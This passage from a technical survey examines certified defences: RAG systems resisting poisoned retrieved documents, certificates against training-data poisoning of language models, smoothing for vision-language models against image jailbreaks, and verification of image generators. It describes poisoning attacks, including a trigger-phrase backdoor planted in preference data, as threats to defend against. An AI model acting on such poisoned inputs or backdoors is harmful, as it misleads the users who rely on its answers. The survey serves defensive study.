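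Under two known attacks, the ordinary system's accuracy fell to 5% and 16%, while RobustRAG's was 72% in both cases. RobustRAG's accuracy under the worst possible attack is therefore between 38%, its certified accuracy, and 72%. On a multiple-choice version of the dataset, where the system can count votes directly, certified accuracy was 71%. Much of this difference in certified accuracy is probably because free text is harder to combine.

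A model that reads no documents is a useful baseline because corrupted documents can't affect it, so its clean accuracy is also its certified accuracy. On RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B answered only 8% of questions correctly without documents, so RobustRAG's certified accuracy of 38% is a clear gain. On Natural Questions, another set of short questions, Mistral-7B answered 30% correctly without documents. The two versions of RobustRAG had certified accuracies of 26% and 29% there, no better than ignoring the documents, although their clean accuracy was about twice that of the model without documents.

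### Following every possible long answer

Keywords lose too much information for answers several sentences long, so RobustRAG builds these answers by combining the documents' influence one token at a time. The model computes next-token probabilities from each document separately, and RobustRAG adds them across documents. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG uses that token. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any documents, which the attacker can't influence directly.

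A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one malicious document can change the lead by at most 1. Suppose η is 4. If the leading token is ahead by more than 5 on the honest documents, RobustRAG always chooses it. If the lead is 3 or less, RobustRAG always uses the token chosen without documents. If the lead is between 3 and 5, the attacker can decide which of these two tokens RobustRAG uses.

The certification procedure follows both possibilities to the end of the answer, much as CROP follows every action an attacker could force. If every route contained ten tokens with two possibilities each, there would be 1,024 possible answers. A language model acting as a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the lowest score is the certificate. A few experiments had over a thousand possible answers, so Xiang and colleagues scored a random 100 of them. Those results are estimates rather than guarantees,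 because the sample may not have included the worst answer.

The table gives the average scores for 50 short biographies, with η = 4 and one malicious document out of ten.

| Model | No documents | Ordinary system | RobustRAG | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.4 | 78.4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |

The guaranteed score was more than twice the score without documents for Llama 2, but lower than the score without documents for Mistral-7B. The guarantee applies to the judge's score, so its meaningfulness depends on how accurate the judge is.

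### Bounding an embedding instead of an answer

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) combines the retrieved documents before the model writes anything. In the standard setting, the system retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins each group's three embeddings into one long vector, then finds the group whose vector is the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of the vectors. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings as its context.

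If one document is malicious, 35 of the 56 groups don't contain it, so most groups are clean. If two are malicious, only 20 groups are clean, so clean groups are no longer the majority.

The theorem limits the angle between the centre the system selects from clean documents and the one it selects after an attack. Let R be a radius such that, whatever the attacker does, a ball of radius R around the clean centre still contains more than half of the vectors. A ball of radius at most R around the centre selected after the attack also contains more than half of them. Two majorities must share at least one vector, so the two centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact smallest ball takes too long, so Tan and colleagues use an approximation, which raises the limit to three times the computed radius.

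A bounded embedding does not guarantee a correct answer. The theorem doesn't cover how the language model uses its context, and a text that names Everest as the highest mountain may have a similar embedding to one that names Fuji. To guarantee the answer, one would also have to prove that every context within the permitted angle leads to a correct answer. The model also receives a weighted average of the joined vector's parts, whereas the theorem directly bounds only the joined vector.

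The published limits are also very wide. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, they averaged about 69 to 82 degrees (1.21 to 1.43 radians), depending on the attack. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero. For the Vicuna model, some averages were above 90 degrees, and one reached 134.

When there are more than 200 groups, PRA-RAG examines a random 200. Tan and colleagues prove that the radius computed from this sample is unlikely to be too large, but an upper limit on the damage holds only if the radius isn't too small. They report that the sampled and full results were close, which supports using the figures as estimates but doesn't make them certificates.

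The paper also describes the method's robustness as independent of how clean and malicious texts are distributed. But to show that the system selects a clean group, it assumes that groups containing a malicious document lie outside the cluster of clean groups. An attacker could try to violate this assumption by copying an honest document and changing only the answer.

In tests with one poisoned document out of eight, PRA-RAG gave the attacker's chosen answer less often than RobustRAG, but it wasn't always more accurate. With Mistral-7B on three datasets, the attack succeeded 1% to 3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 9% to 24% of the time against RobustRAG. PRA-RAG's accuracy was 62%, 63% and 37%, while RobustRAG's was 66%, 66% and 56%. The tests used existing attacks with their standard settings, so they don't show how well PRA-RAG would resist an attacker who targets its selection rule.

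### Stability and validity under poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model earlier, by altering its training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two properties that a certificate could guarantee against such an attacker. An answer is stable at a budget of k if changing up to k training examples can't alter any of its tokens. It is valid at that budget if no such change can make the model produce any output on a preset list of harmful ones.

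Stability matters for instructions such as "Add 2.3 g of copper sulphate", where any change to the number could be a mistake. For advice on cleaning a kitchen, it doesn't matter whether the answer begins with "You" or "To", as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Validity allows harmless changes like this but rules out the dangerous advice, provided the harmful wording is on the list.

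To certify either property, Ghitu and Wicker extend a method that Levine and Feizi developed for classifiers. They divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each. The models then vote on every token. Changing one training example affects only one shard and therefore only one vote. As with rewritten documents, k changes cannot overturn a lead of more than 2k votes.

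Each vote also depends on the earlier tokens. All the models vote on the first token, and the winner becomes part of the input for the next vote. If the attacker can't change the first token, the second vote starts from the same text as it would without the attack, and so on. The smallest lead in the sequence therefore determines the attack budget up to which the whole answer stays the same.

Validity is usually easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request. "I" gets 10 votes, "Sorry" 8, "Sure" 1 and "The" 1. An attacker can make "Sorry" win by changing two votes, but that is harmless. To make "Sure" win, the attacker must change six examples, moving four votes from "I" and two from "Sorry", so that "Sure" has seven votes and the other two have six each.

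The formula in the paper gives 7 in this case because it counts all the votes the harmful token ends up with, including those it had at the start. The error can be much larger. If 300 of 500 models choose one tool and 200 choose another, changing 51 votes reverses the result, but the formula gives 250 for the second tool. The correct calculation subtracts the votes the harmful option already had. If the experiments used the printed formula, some of the validity results below are too high.

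### Results for tool calls and preference training

Ghitu and Wicker first certified a model that chooses which software tool to call, such as a tool that transfers money. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and trained a model with about a billion parameters on each. The median certified budget was 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data. The largest possible budget with 500 models is about 250. If the certified budget is the smallest over all 149 other tools, the models must have agreed almost completely in at least half of the tests. In that case, the error in the formula would barely affect this median, though it could affect lower budgets considerably.

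The models together chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without this training. A wrong choice can also be certified, because the certificate guarantees only that the attacker can't switch the call to another tool. On one graphics processor, a call took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers of each model made calls about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median budget to 163.

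They also studied preference training, in which a model learns people's preferences from pairs of answers. They used only 20 shards for this, so no certificate for a single answer can cover more than nine changed examples. The table gives the results for OLMo-1B. The validity columns refer to one particular unsafe answer to each prompt, and the token counts are averages.

| Changed examples | First token stable | Tokens certified stable | First token valid | Tokens certified valid |
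|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 6.1 | 100% | 20.8 |
| 5 | 70.2% | 1.4 | 99.1% | 19.3 |
| 9 | 45.5% | 0.5 | 54.8% | 9.2 |

With even one changed example, the stability guarantee covered only about six tokens, much less than a typical answer. A different voting rule with a run-off between the top two tokens raised this to about eight. Ghitu and Wicker also certify groups of 100 prompts together. With nine changed examples, this raised the average length covered from 9.2 to 22.9 tokens, but the group guarantee only limits how many prompts an attacker can affect at once and doesn't protect any particular prompt.

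The voting models also resisted a real attack that altered about 10% of the preference data, far more than the certified budget. The attack was designed so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as a company. It succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% of the time against the 20 voting models. Shorter training may explain part of the improvement, because each voting model trained for 250 steps and the single model trained for 5,000.

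Ghitu and Wicker list instruction following as a third setting for their guarantees, but their experiments cover only tool calls and preference training. In both, the guarantee covers only data from the last stage of training. All the models start from the same pretrained model, so an attacker who corrupted that model could affect every vote.

### The cost of keeping documents apart

Answering a question may require facts from several documents. To find out where a film's director was born, a system might need one page that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Neither page is enough alone, so a system that answers from each page separately would say "I don't know" both times.

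For questions that require several documents, RobustRAG can process documents in small groups, but one malicious document then corrupts its whole group. Ten documents in groups of three also give only four votes. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting these questions into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each, but leave this to future work. The loss of accuracy may depend on the model. Tan and colleagues tested RobustRAG without an attack on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents. Its accuracy was 57% with Mistral-7B and 44% with Vicuna, compared with 55% for an ordinary system using either model.

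*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RobustRAG, criticizes the earlier method for losing information and struggling with complex answers. The new system also generates an answer from each document, but uses these answers only to find contradictions. It selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of highly ranked documents. The language model then reads the selected documents together, so it can combine facts from them.

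The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. If at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the program that detects contradictions is accurate enough, the probability of selecting any malicious document approaches zero as the number of documents grows. With eight honest and two malicious documents, the program must report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. Its published accuracy is about 91% on ordinary pairs of sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult ones, but these figures don't establish that it meets the theorem's conditions. An attacker can also write documents to mislead it.

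Generating a separate answer from each document also takes more computation, though less than the number of runs suggests, because each run reads only one document. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. Tan and colleagues measured 26 to 27 seconds per question for RobustRAG and about 6 seconds for PRA-RAG. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) also describes the growing number of model runs as a heavy computational burden for real-time use.

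### The need for an honest majority

All of these guarantees fail once the attacker controls enough of the votes. RobustRAG's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA fell to zero when five of the ten documents were malicious. In practice, fewer malicious documents are often enough, because honest documents count only if they contain the answer. If only two of ten pages answer an obscure question, two malicious pages are enough to match their votes.

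Better retrieval can reduce the number of malicious documents retrieved but can't exclude them all. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents two defences for the retrieval stage but acknowledges that they may fail if a false document closely matches the question. A retriever can't detect the error without access to the correct facts.

The budget also counts corrupted documents rather than the attacker's actions. If six of the ten documents copy a statement from the same encyclopedia page, a single edit to that page could eventually corrupt all six. A certificate for one corrupted document wouldn't cover that edit.

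## Certifying image reconstruction when the output has no label

A program that restores a damaged photograph or medical scan produces no label to certify, so a certificate can only bound how much its output changes. The main difficulty is choosing how to measure that change.

### A worst-case score for an autoencoder

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that rebuilds it. The encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for each of the few dozen numbers that make up the latent input. The model draws these numbers from Gaussian distributions with those means and standard deviations, and the decoder turns them into an image. The decoder can also produce new images from latent inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian.

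Training aims to make real images probable under the model. Computing that probability exactly would require considering every latent input that could have produced the image, so training maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

log p(x) ≥ C − E‖x − g(z)‖²/(2σ₀²) − KL.

Here g(z) is the rebuilt image, E is the average over random latent inputs z, and C and σ₀ are constants. KL measures how far the encoder's Gaussians are from the standard Gaussian, and it is never negative. An image scores well if the model can rebuild it accurately from a typical latent input.

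An attacker can change a real image slightly so that its score drops sharply. This matters if a system uses the score to flag abnormal inputs. *Provably robust deep generative models* (Condessa and Kolter, 2020) uses interval bounds to compute a lower bound on the score under any change of up to ε per pixel, then trains the model to raise that bound.

The intervals pass through the encoder, the random draw and the decoder, which gives a range for every rebuilt pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.7, the attacker can change it by up to 0.1, and its rebuilt value lies between 0.55 and 0.75. The largest possible error is 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25, so this pixel adds at most 0.0625 to the squared error. The KL term is also easy to bound, because its largest value occurs at an end of each interval. But the bound is pessimistic, because the intervals don't account for the rebuilt pixel usually moving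 with the original.

Condessa and Kolter tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 50 latent numbers. The table gives average scores on test images, where higher is better. The worst-case scores use the same ε as in training. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps.

| ε in training | MNIST: unaltered / worst case | CIFAR-10: unaltered / worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | −28.4 / – | −76.1 / – |
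| 0.01 | −32.4 / −36.1 | −92.7 / −111.6 |
| 0.02 | −34.0 / −39.2 | −97.4 / −132.1 |
| 0.05 | −36.8 / −44.4 | −105.2 / −193.9 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 / −54.5 | −138.6 / −296.5 |

Robust training lowered the score on unaltered images, especially on CIFAR-10. It also made newly generated digits less sharp and turned new CIFAR-10 samples into blurs.

On ten test digits, an attack with ε = 0.1 lowered the ordinary model's score from −28.3 to −114.0, but lowered the score of the model trained with ε = 0.1 only from −41.3 to −50.1.

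A high guaranteed score also means that the average reconstruction error is small, because the KL term can only lower the score. The rebuilt image must then resemble the attacked image, which is itself close to the original. But the average over latent inputs has to be estimated by sampling, so a strict certificate would need a margin for sampling error. The printed formula also gives the reconstruction error the wrong sign, which would reward bad reconstructions, although the published scores and pictures fit the correct version.

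The guarantee covers only attacks that make a real image look abnormal. Condessa and Kolter leave the opposite attack, which makes an abnormal image look normal, to future work.

### Limiting how fast the networks can change

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) certifies the distance between reconstructed images directly. It limits the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder, as LipsLev does for text. If the encoder's constant is b and the decoder's is a, changing the input image by a distance of 0.1 moves the mean of the latent input by at most 0.1b, and the decoder turns that shift into a change of at most 0.1ab in its output.

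The random draw complicates this, because the model can rebuild the same image differently each time. The certificate therefore guarantees that, with probability at least P, the rebuilt images from the original and the attacked input are at most r apart. If the encoder's standard deviations are fixed and form a vector of length s, this holds for every change up to

√((1 − P)(r/a)² − 4s²) / b.

A second formula, based on a sharper estimate for Gaussian draws, gives a larger value when P is close to 1.

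The guarantee is the same for every input, and its size depends only on numbers the developer can choose before training. To enforce the Lipschitz constants, the method repeatedly adjusts each layer's weights so that the layer preserves or shrinks lengths, then multiplies the result by a fixed factor.

Barrett and colleagues tested r = 8 and P = 0.5 on MNIST. With s = 0.1 and both constants at 5, the formula guarantees these values for changes of length up to 0.22. Raising both constants to 10 lowers the limit to 0.05. If the constants stay at 5 and P rises to 0.99, the second formula lowers the limit from 0.22 to about 0.13.

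The distance of 8 is the weak point because it allows 64 (8²) of the 784 pixels to change from black to white, which is enough to add a stroke and turn one digit into another. A smaller r would prevent this, but the certified changes would shrink in proportion or disappear.

In tests, attacks needed larger changes to succeed than the minimum the formulas guarantee, and the constrained models withstood larger attacks than ordinary ones. Constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. Below 5, the rebuilt images were too poor, and above 10, the models were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

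### Two balls that must meet

Both methods require a specially trained autoencoder, but center smoothing (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) works with any model whose outputs can be compared using a distance. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns the ball's centre as the smoothed output.

Suppose the attacker can change the input by at most half the noise scale σ. By the same formula as for classifiers, an event with probability p under noise still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.5) under attack. This bound is one half when p = Φ(0.5), or about 69%. So if a ball of radius R around the clean centre contains slightly more than 69% of the clean outputs, it still contains more than half of the attacked outputs.

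The smallest ball containing at least half of the attacked outputs has a radius of at most R, because the ball of radius R around the clean centre already contains half of them. As in the later proof for PRA-RAG, these two balls must share a point, so the distance between their centres is at most the sum of their radii. The smoothed output therefore moves by at most 2R.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. Any two points in a ball of radius R are at most 2R apart, so a ball of radius 2R around any output in the smallest ball contains all the other outputs in the smallest ball. The attacked ball's radius is then at most 2R instead of R, and the limit rises to R + 2R = 3R.

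Sampling margins raise the required share of outputs further. For a change of twice the noise scale, the share is 97.7% in theory. With the 10,000 samples used for one experiment, it rises to 99.95%, so R has to cover all but about five of the sampled outputs. Even so, for a fixed attack budget, Kumar and Goldstein got smaller certified distances with less noise. Less noise requires R to cover a larger share of the outputs, but it also keeps them closer together.

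The certificate holds with 99% confidence. As with a classifier's radius, a certificate computed for an attacked image also covers the original, so it bounds the distance between the two images' smoothed outputs.

### Faces, generated pictures and reconstructions

Kumar and Goldstein tested three kinds of output, with 50 inputs for each setting. The first was the box that a face detector draws around a face. They measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area the boxes cover. For image changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.5, the median certificate guaranteed an overlap of at least 80%.

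The second was an image from BigGAN, a generator that turns a vector of 128 latent numbers into a picture of 128 × 128 pixels. The attacker shifts this vector by a distance of 0.01 to 0.05. If the numbers come from a standard Gaussian, the vector has a length of about 11, so even the largest shift is less than half a percent of that length. The next section covers a different approach, which certifies whole ranges of latent inputs.

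Kumar and Goldstein measured the difference between pictures with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that runs both pictures through a neural network and adds up the squared differences between the network's internal values. Squared distances satisfy a weaker form of the triangle inequality, with an extra factor of 2, which raises the limit from 3R to 10R. Kumar and Goldstein attribute the faster growth of the certified distance in this experiment to the weaker inequality, but much of the increase comes from squaring, because tripling a distance multiplies its square by nine. Taking the square root first, applying the ordinary proof and squaring the result would give 9R, slightly better than the published limit.

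The third kind of output was an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image rebuilt from 256 numbers. In one task, the attacker changed the image before an autoencoder compressed it to 256 latent numbers. In the other, the model received 256 measurements of the image, and the attacker changed those measurements. The changes had lengths from 0.2 to 1.0. Kumar and Goldstein plot the certified distances but don't state their values.

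*Center Smoothing* gives a clearer reference point for ℓ2 distance in an appendix, which compares it with a simpler method that averages the model's outputs. The simpler method guarantees a distance of at most 19.0 for MNIST and 37.7 for CIFAR-10, and center smoothing gave smaller distances at every tested budget. But the simpler method's guarantee is easy to beat, because a distance of 19.0 allows about 360 of MNIST's 784 pixels to change from black to white.

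Certifying one input took one to three minutes on a single graphics processor. By default, the method used 10,000 model runs to find the centre and a million to compute the certificate.

### What smoothing does to the picture

Averaging many pictures blurs edges that fall in slightly different places. Center smoothing avoids this because it returns one of the pictures the model produced. It is also less sensitive to outliers. If 1% of the noisy copies produce a completely different picture, they affect the average but usually not the chosen center.

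The chosen picture still comes from a noisy input, so it may lack detail that the noise hid. In all of Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, the distance between the smoothed output and the ordinary one was well below the certified distance, and the example pictures looked similar. They trained all their models on noisy data except the ready-made face detector and BigGAN. When they trained the reconstruction models without noise, both the smoothed pictures and the certificates got worse.

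A model that returns the same grey blur for every input would have a perfect certificate, as would a classifier that ignores its input. A more useful bound adds the model's error on the clean image to the movement the certificate allows. If the smoothed reconstruction is 4 units from the true image and the certificate allows it to move 3 units, the attacked output is at most 7 units from the true image.

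### Whether close images look alike

Two changes of the same ℓ2 length can look very different. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 is a change of length 2.8 and leaves the digit easy to read. Turning eight black pixels white is a change of the same length, but it could close the gap that distinguishes one digit from another.

For their reconstruction tests, Kumar and Goldstein used total variation distance, which they describe as a good measure of perceptual similarity. It compares the differences between neighbouring pixels in the two images. Adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change these differences, so an all-black image and an all-white one have a distance of zero.

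The measure can also rank changes in the wrong order. If an 8 × 8 pixel patch, which could be a tumour in a medical scan, becomes brighter by 0.5, only its edges count. The distance is then 16, about 1% of the maximum of 1,458 for MNIST-sized images. A checkerboard that alternately raises and lowers pixels by 0.01 would be almost invisible, but it gives a larger distance of about 29.

LPIPS generally agrees better with human judgement, but it relies on a neural network that may itself have adversarial examples. Two pictures could therefore produce similar internal values in the network and still look different to a person. A certificate bounds the distance the network computes, so whether the pictures look alike depends on how reliable the network is.

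### Certifying a category instead

If only one property of the output matters, a system can check that property and ignore other differences. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions about images in text. The method adds noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each with the same question, and uses a second model, called an oracle, to sort the answers into categories. The usual smoothing formula for classifiers then gives a radius within which the most common category can't change.

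The categories might be "harmful" and "harmless", a robot's possible commands, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The same approach could certify that a restored scan still shows a tumour, if there were a classifier accurate enough to check. The certificate would allow harmless changes in brightness, but it wouldn't cover any detail that the categories leave out.

Seferis and colleagues tested the open model LLaVA 1.6 on harmful requests from an earlier attack, in which an altered image makes the model comply instead of refusing. The oracle was Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. With σ = 0.5, the average radius was similar to those of smoothed image classifiers. At least one request could not be certified because most of the answers to it were harmful even without an attack.

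With 100 noisy copies, the average radius was about half as large as with 10,000, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. On four graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer.

The oracle can make mistakes. If it mislabels a share e of the answers in each category and labels a share q as harmless, the true harmless share is

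(q − e)/(1 − 2e).

For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe estimate whenever the error rate is below one half. But their proof assumes that the oracle is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle recognizes all of these but also labels 20% of the harmful ones as harmless. Then q is 68%, and the computed radius is 0.23 instead of 0.13. Within the larger radius, the oracle is still guaranteed to label most answers harmless, but there is no guarantee that most of them really are.

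Grouping answers by meaning can also produce groups that depend on the order in which the answers arrive, because the procedure compares each new answer with earlier ones. For example, an oracle might treat "a large dog" as equivalent to both "a dog" and "a large animal" without treating those two as equivalent to each other. The smoothing proof needs fixed categories, which this procedure doesn't provide.

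Smoothing certifies only the vote, although Seferis and colleagues describe the radius as a lower bound for the original model. A single answer to the attacked image, without noise, could still be harmful. The certificate also assumes that the attacker changes only the image, so it doesn't cover a reworded request.

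## Verifying every image a generator produces from a range of inputs

Center smoothing limits how much a generated picture can change when its latent input shifts slightly. For many purposes, however, the picture may change a lot as long as some property stays the same. For example, a beard classifier should give the same answer whether a head faces left or right, although turning the head changes most of the pixels. If a generator can draw the head at every angle, one can feed its output into the classifier and treat the two networks as one. A certificate for the combined network then covers every picture the generator draws from a chosen range of latent inputs.

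*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) uses the straight line between two latent inputs as the range. To show a head turning, an encoder computes one latent input from a photograph and the other from its mirror image. A decoder, which serves as the generator, turns the points in between into pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The verifier is called ApproxLine in this paper and GenProve in the published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021).

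### A generator with one pixel

Suppose a generator receives a requested brightness z between 0 and 1 and draws a single pixel of brightness G(z) = max(0, 2z − 1). The pixel may be darker than requested, but by less than 0.6. The property to prove is therefore that

f = G(z) − z + 0.6

is positive for every z.

Both G(z) and z range from 0 to 1. Interval bounds treat them as independent, so they allow f to be anywhere from 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4 to 1 − 0 + 0.6 = 1.6, which doesn't establish whether f is positive or negative.

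Splitting the range at z = 0.5, where the pixel starts to brighten, gives an exact answer. Below 0.5 the pixel is black and f = 0.6 − z, which falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Above 0.5, f = z − 0.4, which rises from 0.1 to 0.6. So f is always at least 0.1, and the pixel is never more than 0.5 too dark.

Now suppose the pixel may be at most 0.4 too dark, so f must be at least 0.2. This requirement fails for z between 0.4 and 0.6 but holds on the remaining 80% of the range. The 80% measures probabilistic robustness for a uniformly random z, but an attacker who can choose z could pick 0.5 and violate the requirement every time.

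### Following a line through the layers

ApproxLine does the same for networks with thousands of neurons. It starts with a line segment in the latent space. Multiplying by a layer's weights keeps the segment straight, so ApproxLine only computes the endpoints. At each ReLU layer, it finds every point where a neuron's sum crosses zero and cuts the segment there. Each neuron is then either active or zero across a whole piece, so the piece stays straight. After the last layer, the chain of pieces describes the possible outputs exactly.

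Sotoudeh and Thakur used this exact method in 2019. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and generators produce especially many. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) notes that sending a line through a useful decoder takes a lot of computation.

To save memory, ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes, which it sends through the later layers using interval bounds. It does this only for chains with more than 1,000 points. It keeps long segments exact, because a box around a long diagonal segment would contain many points far from the line. If the graphics processor still runs out of memory, ApproxLine starts again with coarser settings.

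Each segment or box has a weight equal to the share of the original line it represents. ApproxLine adds up the weights of all segments, or parts of segments, that satisfy the property and of all boxes in which every point satisfies it. This sum is a lower bound on the share of the line where the property holds. Adding the weights of the boxes that only partly satisfy the property gives an upper bound. If every segment and box satisfies the property entirely, ApproxLine gives a worst-case guarantee for the whole line.

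In the one-pixel example, suppose ApproxLine uses a box for z between 0.9 and 1. The pixel's brightness is then between 0.8 and 1, and interval bounds put f between 0.4 and 0.7. The whole box satisfies f ≥ 0.2, so this approximation doesn't make the result less precise. A second box for z between 0.5 and 0.7 gives f between −0.1 and 0.5, which is inconclusive. Outside the second box, the property holds on 70% of the full range, and the second box covers another 20%. ApproxLine would therefore report a share between 70% and 90%. The exact share is 80%.

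Linear relaxation and zonotopes enclose a generator's possible pictures in a convex set, which also contains the average of any two of them. The average of a head facing left and the same head facing right looks like a double exposure, and a classifier could give any answer for it. A verifier can reduce this problem by first splitting the line of inputs into short pieces, as branch and bound does.

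### Proofs about faces

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A decoder with 74,128 neurons generated 64 × 64 pixel faces, and a classifier with 24,676 neurons checked them for 40 attributes, such as baldness. Together, the networks had almost as many neurons as the largest networks complete verifiers could handle in 2022, and they had not been trained to be easy to certify. ApproxLine could handle them because it had to cover only a line, rather than every small change to every pixel.

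The first test used 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes. For each pair, ApproxLine bounded the share of the line on which the classifier's answers stayed the same. On average, the upper and lower bounds were less than 0.2 percentage points apart, and the calculation took less than 30 seconds on one GPU. The exact method often ran out of memory, and a fast method based on zonotopes proved nothing. In a separate test on handwritten digits, two more precise zonotope methods also proved nothing. The exact method succeeded in that test but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

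Mirman and colleagues also tried estimating the shares from random points on the line, but this often took longer than the 60-second limit. They required an interval no wider than 0.2 percentage points with 99.99% confidence. For an attribute that stays the same on 90% of the line, that takes about 1.4 million pictures. An interval ten times as wide would take only about 14,000, so sampling is reasonable for a rough estimate, but it can't prove that an attribute never changes.

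In the second test, ApproxLine compared four autoencoders on a single photograph and its mirror image. Even for the worst autoencoder, it proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same on the whole line. Every attribute without a proof changed somewhere on the line. Each calculation took between 30 and 50 seconds.

The third test added a moustache to one face by moving its latent input in a direction learned from 80,000 training images. ApproxLine proved that 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole line. The answer for "no beard" was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

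These limits are very tight, but the share is hard to interpret because equal steps along a latent line don't necessarily produce equal turns of the head or equal changes in the moustache. The line also starts from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the photograph, so the certificate doesn't cover the original unless the reconstruction is perfect. The second and third tests each used one face, so they don't show how often such proofs succeed.

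It can also be unclear which network is at fault when a proof fails. The "no beard" answer may have changed because the classifier mistook a moustache for a beard, or because the generator added stubble as well as the moustache. The method can test either network if the other is trusted, but if neither is trusted, it shows only whether the two agree.

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) later applied the idea to more kinds of change in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*. They describe many changes to an image, from geometry to facial features, as directions in a generator's latent space.

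### Asking for robustness on all images

Certified accuracy describes only the images in a test set. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, define robustness over the much larger set of images a generator can produce. They draw a random latent input and ask whether the classifier gives the right answer for every latent input within a distance ε of it. The classifier is globally robust if this is true with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance.

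Estimating this probability to within about one percentage point requires 10,000 random latent inputs and a separate proof for each. At the time, a proof for a medium-sized network took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, so at one minute each, 10,000 proofs would take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore searched for failures instead. In less than a minute, they could find two nearby latent inputs whose pictures got different answers.

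In a test of plain accuracy, eight classifiers scored between 99.2% and 99.9% on the ordinary test set of digits, but between 92.8% and 97.7% on digits from a generator trained with rotated, slanted and shifted examples. Classifiers with similar test-set accuracy can therefore differ more on generated images.

However, the generator may have caused some of the errors. Five people correctly identified 96 of 100 generated digits, and the other four were unreadable or looked like the wrong digit. On digits from a generator trained without the extra examples, every classifier gave the intended label more than 97% of the time. If the 100 digits were typical of that generator, the classifiers must have given the intended label to some digits that people couldn't identify correctly, so a score above 96% would not be evidence of better recognition.

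### Certifying against fog and slanted writing

No simple formula describes all the ways fog can change a photograph, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generator on pairs of clear and altered images. The generator takes a clear image and a latent input and produces an altered version of that image. For each image, it also computes an average latent input and a standard deviation. The perturbation set contains every version the generator produces from a latent input within δ standard deviations of the average.

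These generators end in a layer of sigmoids, S-shaped functions that turn any number into a brightness between 0 and 1. The verifier needs straight pieces, so it first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines and searches for a counterexample. If a counterexample depends on a brightness that the real sigmoid can't produce, the method adds a bent line that touches the sigmoid at that point and excludes the impossible value, then searches again. For one pair of networks and slanted digits, this refinement raised the average certified δ from 0.139 to 0.157, but also raised the average time from 8 to 84 seconds.

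The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method certified for each kind of change. The classifiers had ordinary training.

| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Size | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

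An image without a certificate may have a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time. Average times ranged from about 3 seconds for the easiest changes to more than 4 minutes for fog at δ = 0.5.

Even the largest δ covers only changes close to the average one. A Gaussian number falls within half a standard deviation of its mean 38% of the time. If the latent input had eight such numbers, all eight would fall within that range only about once in 2,000 draws. Certifying 11 images against fog at δ = 0.5 is therefore a much weaker result than certifying them against all the fog the generator can produce.

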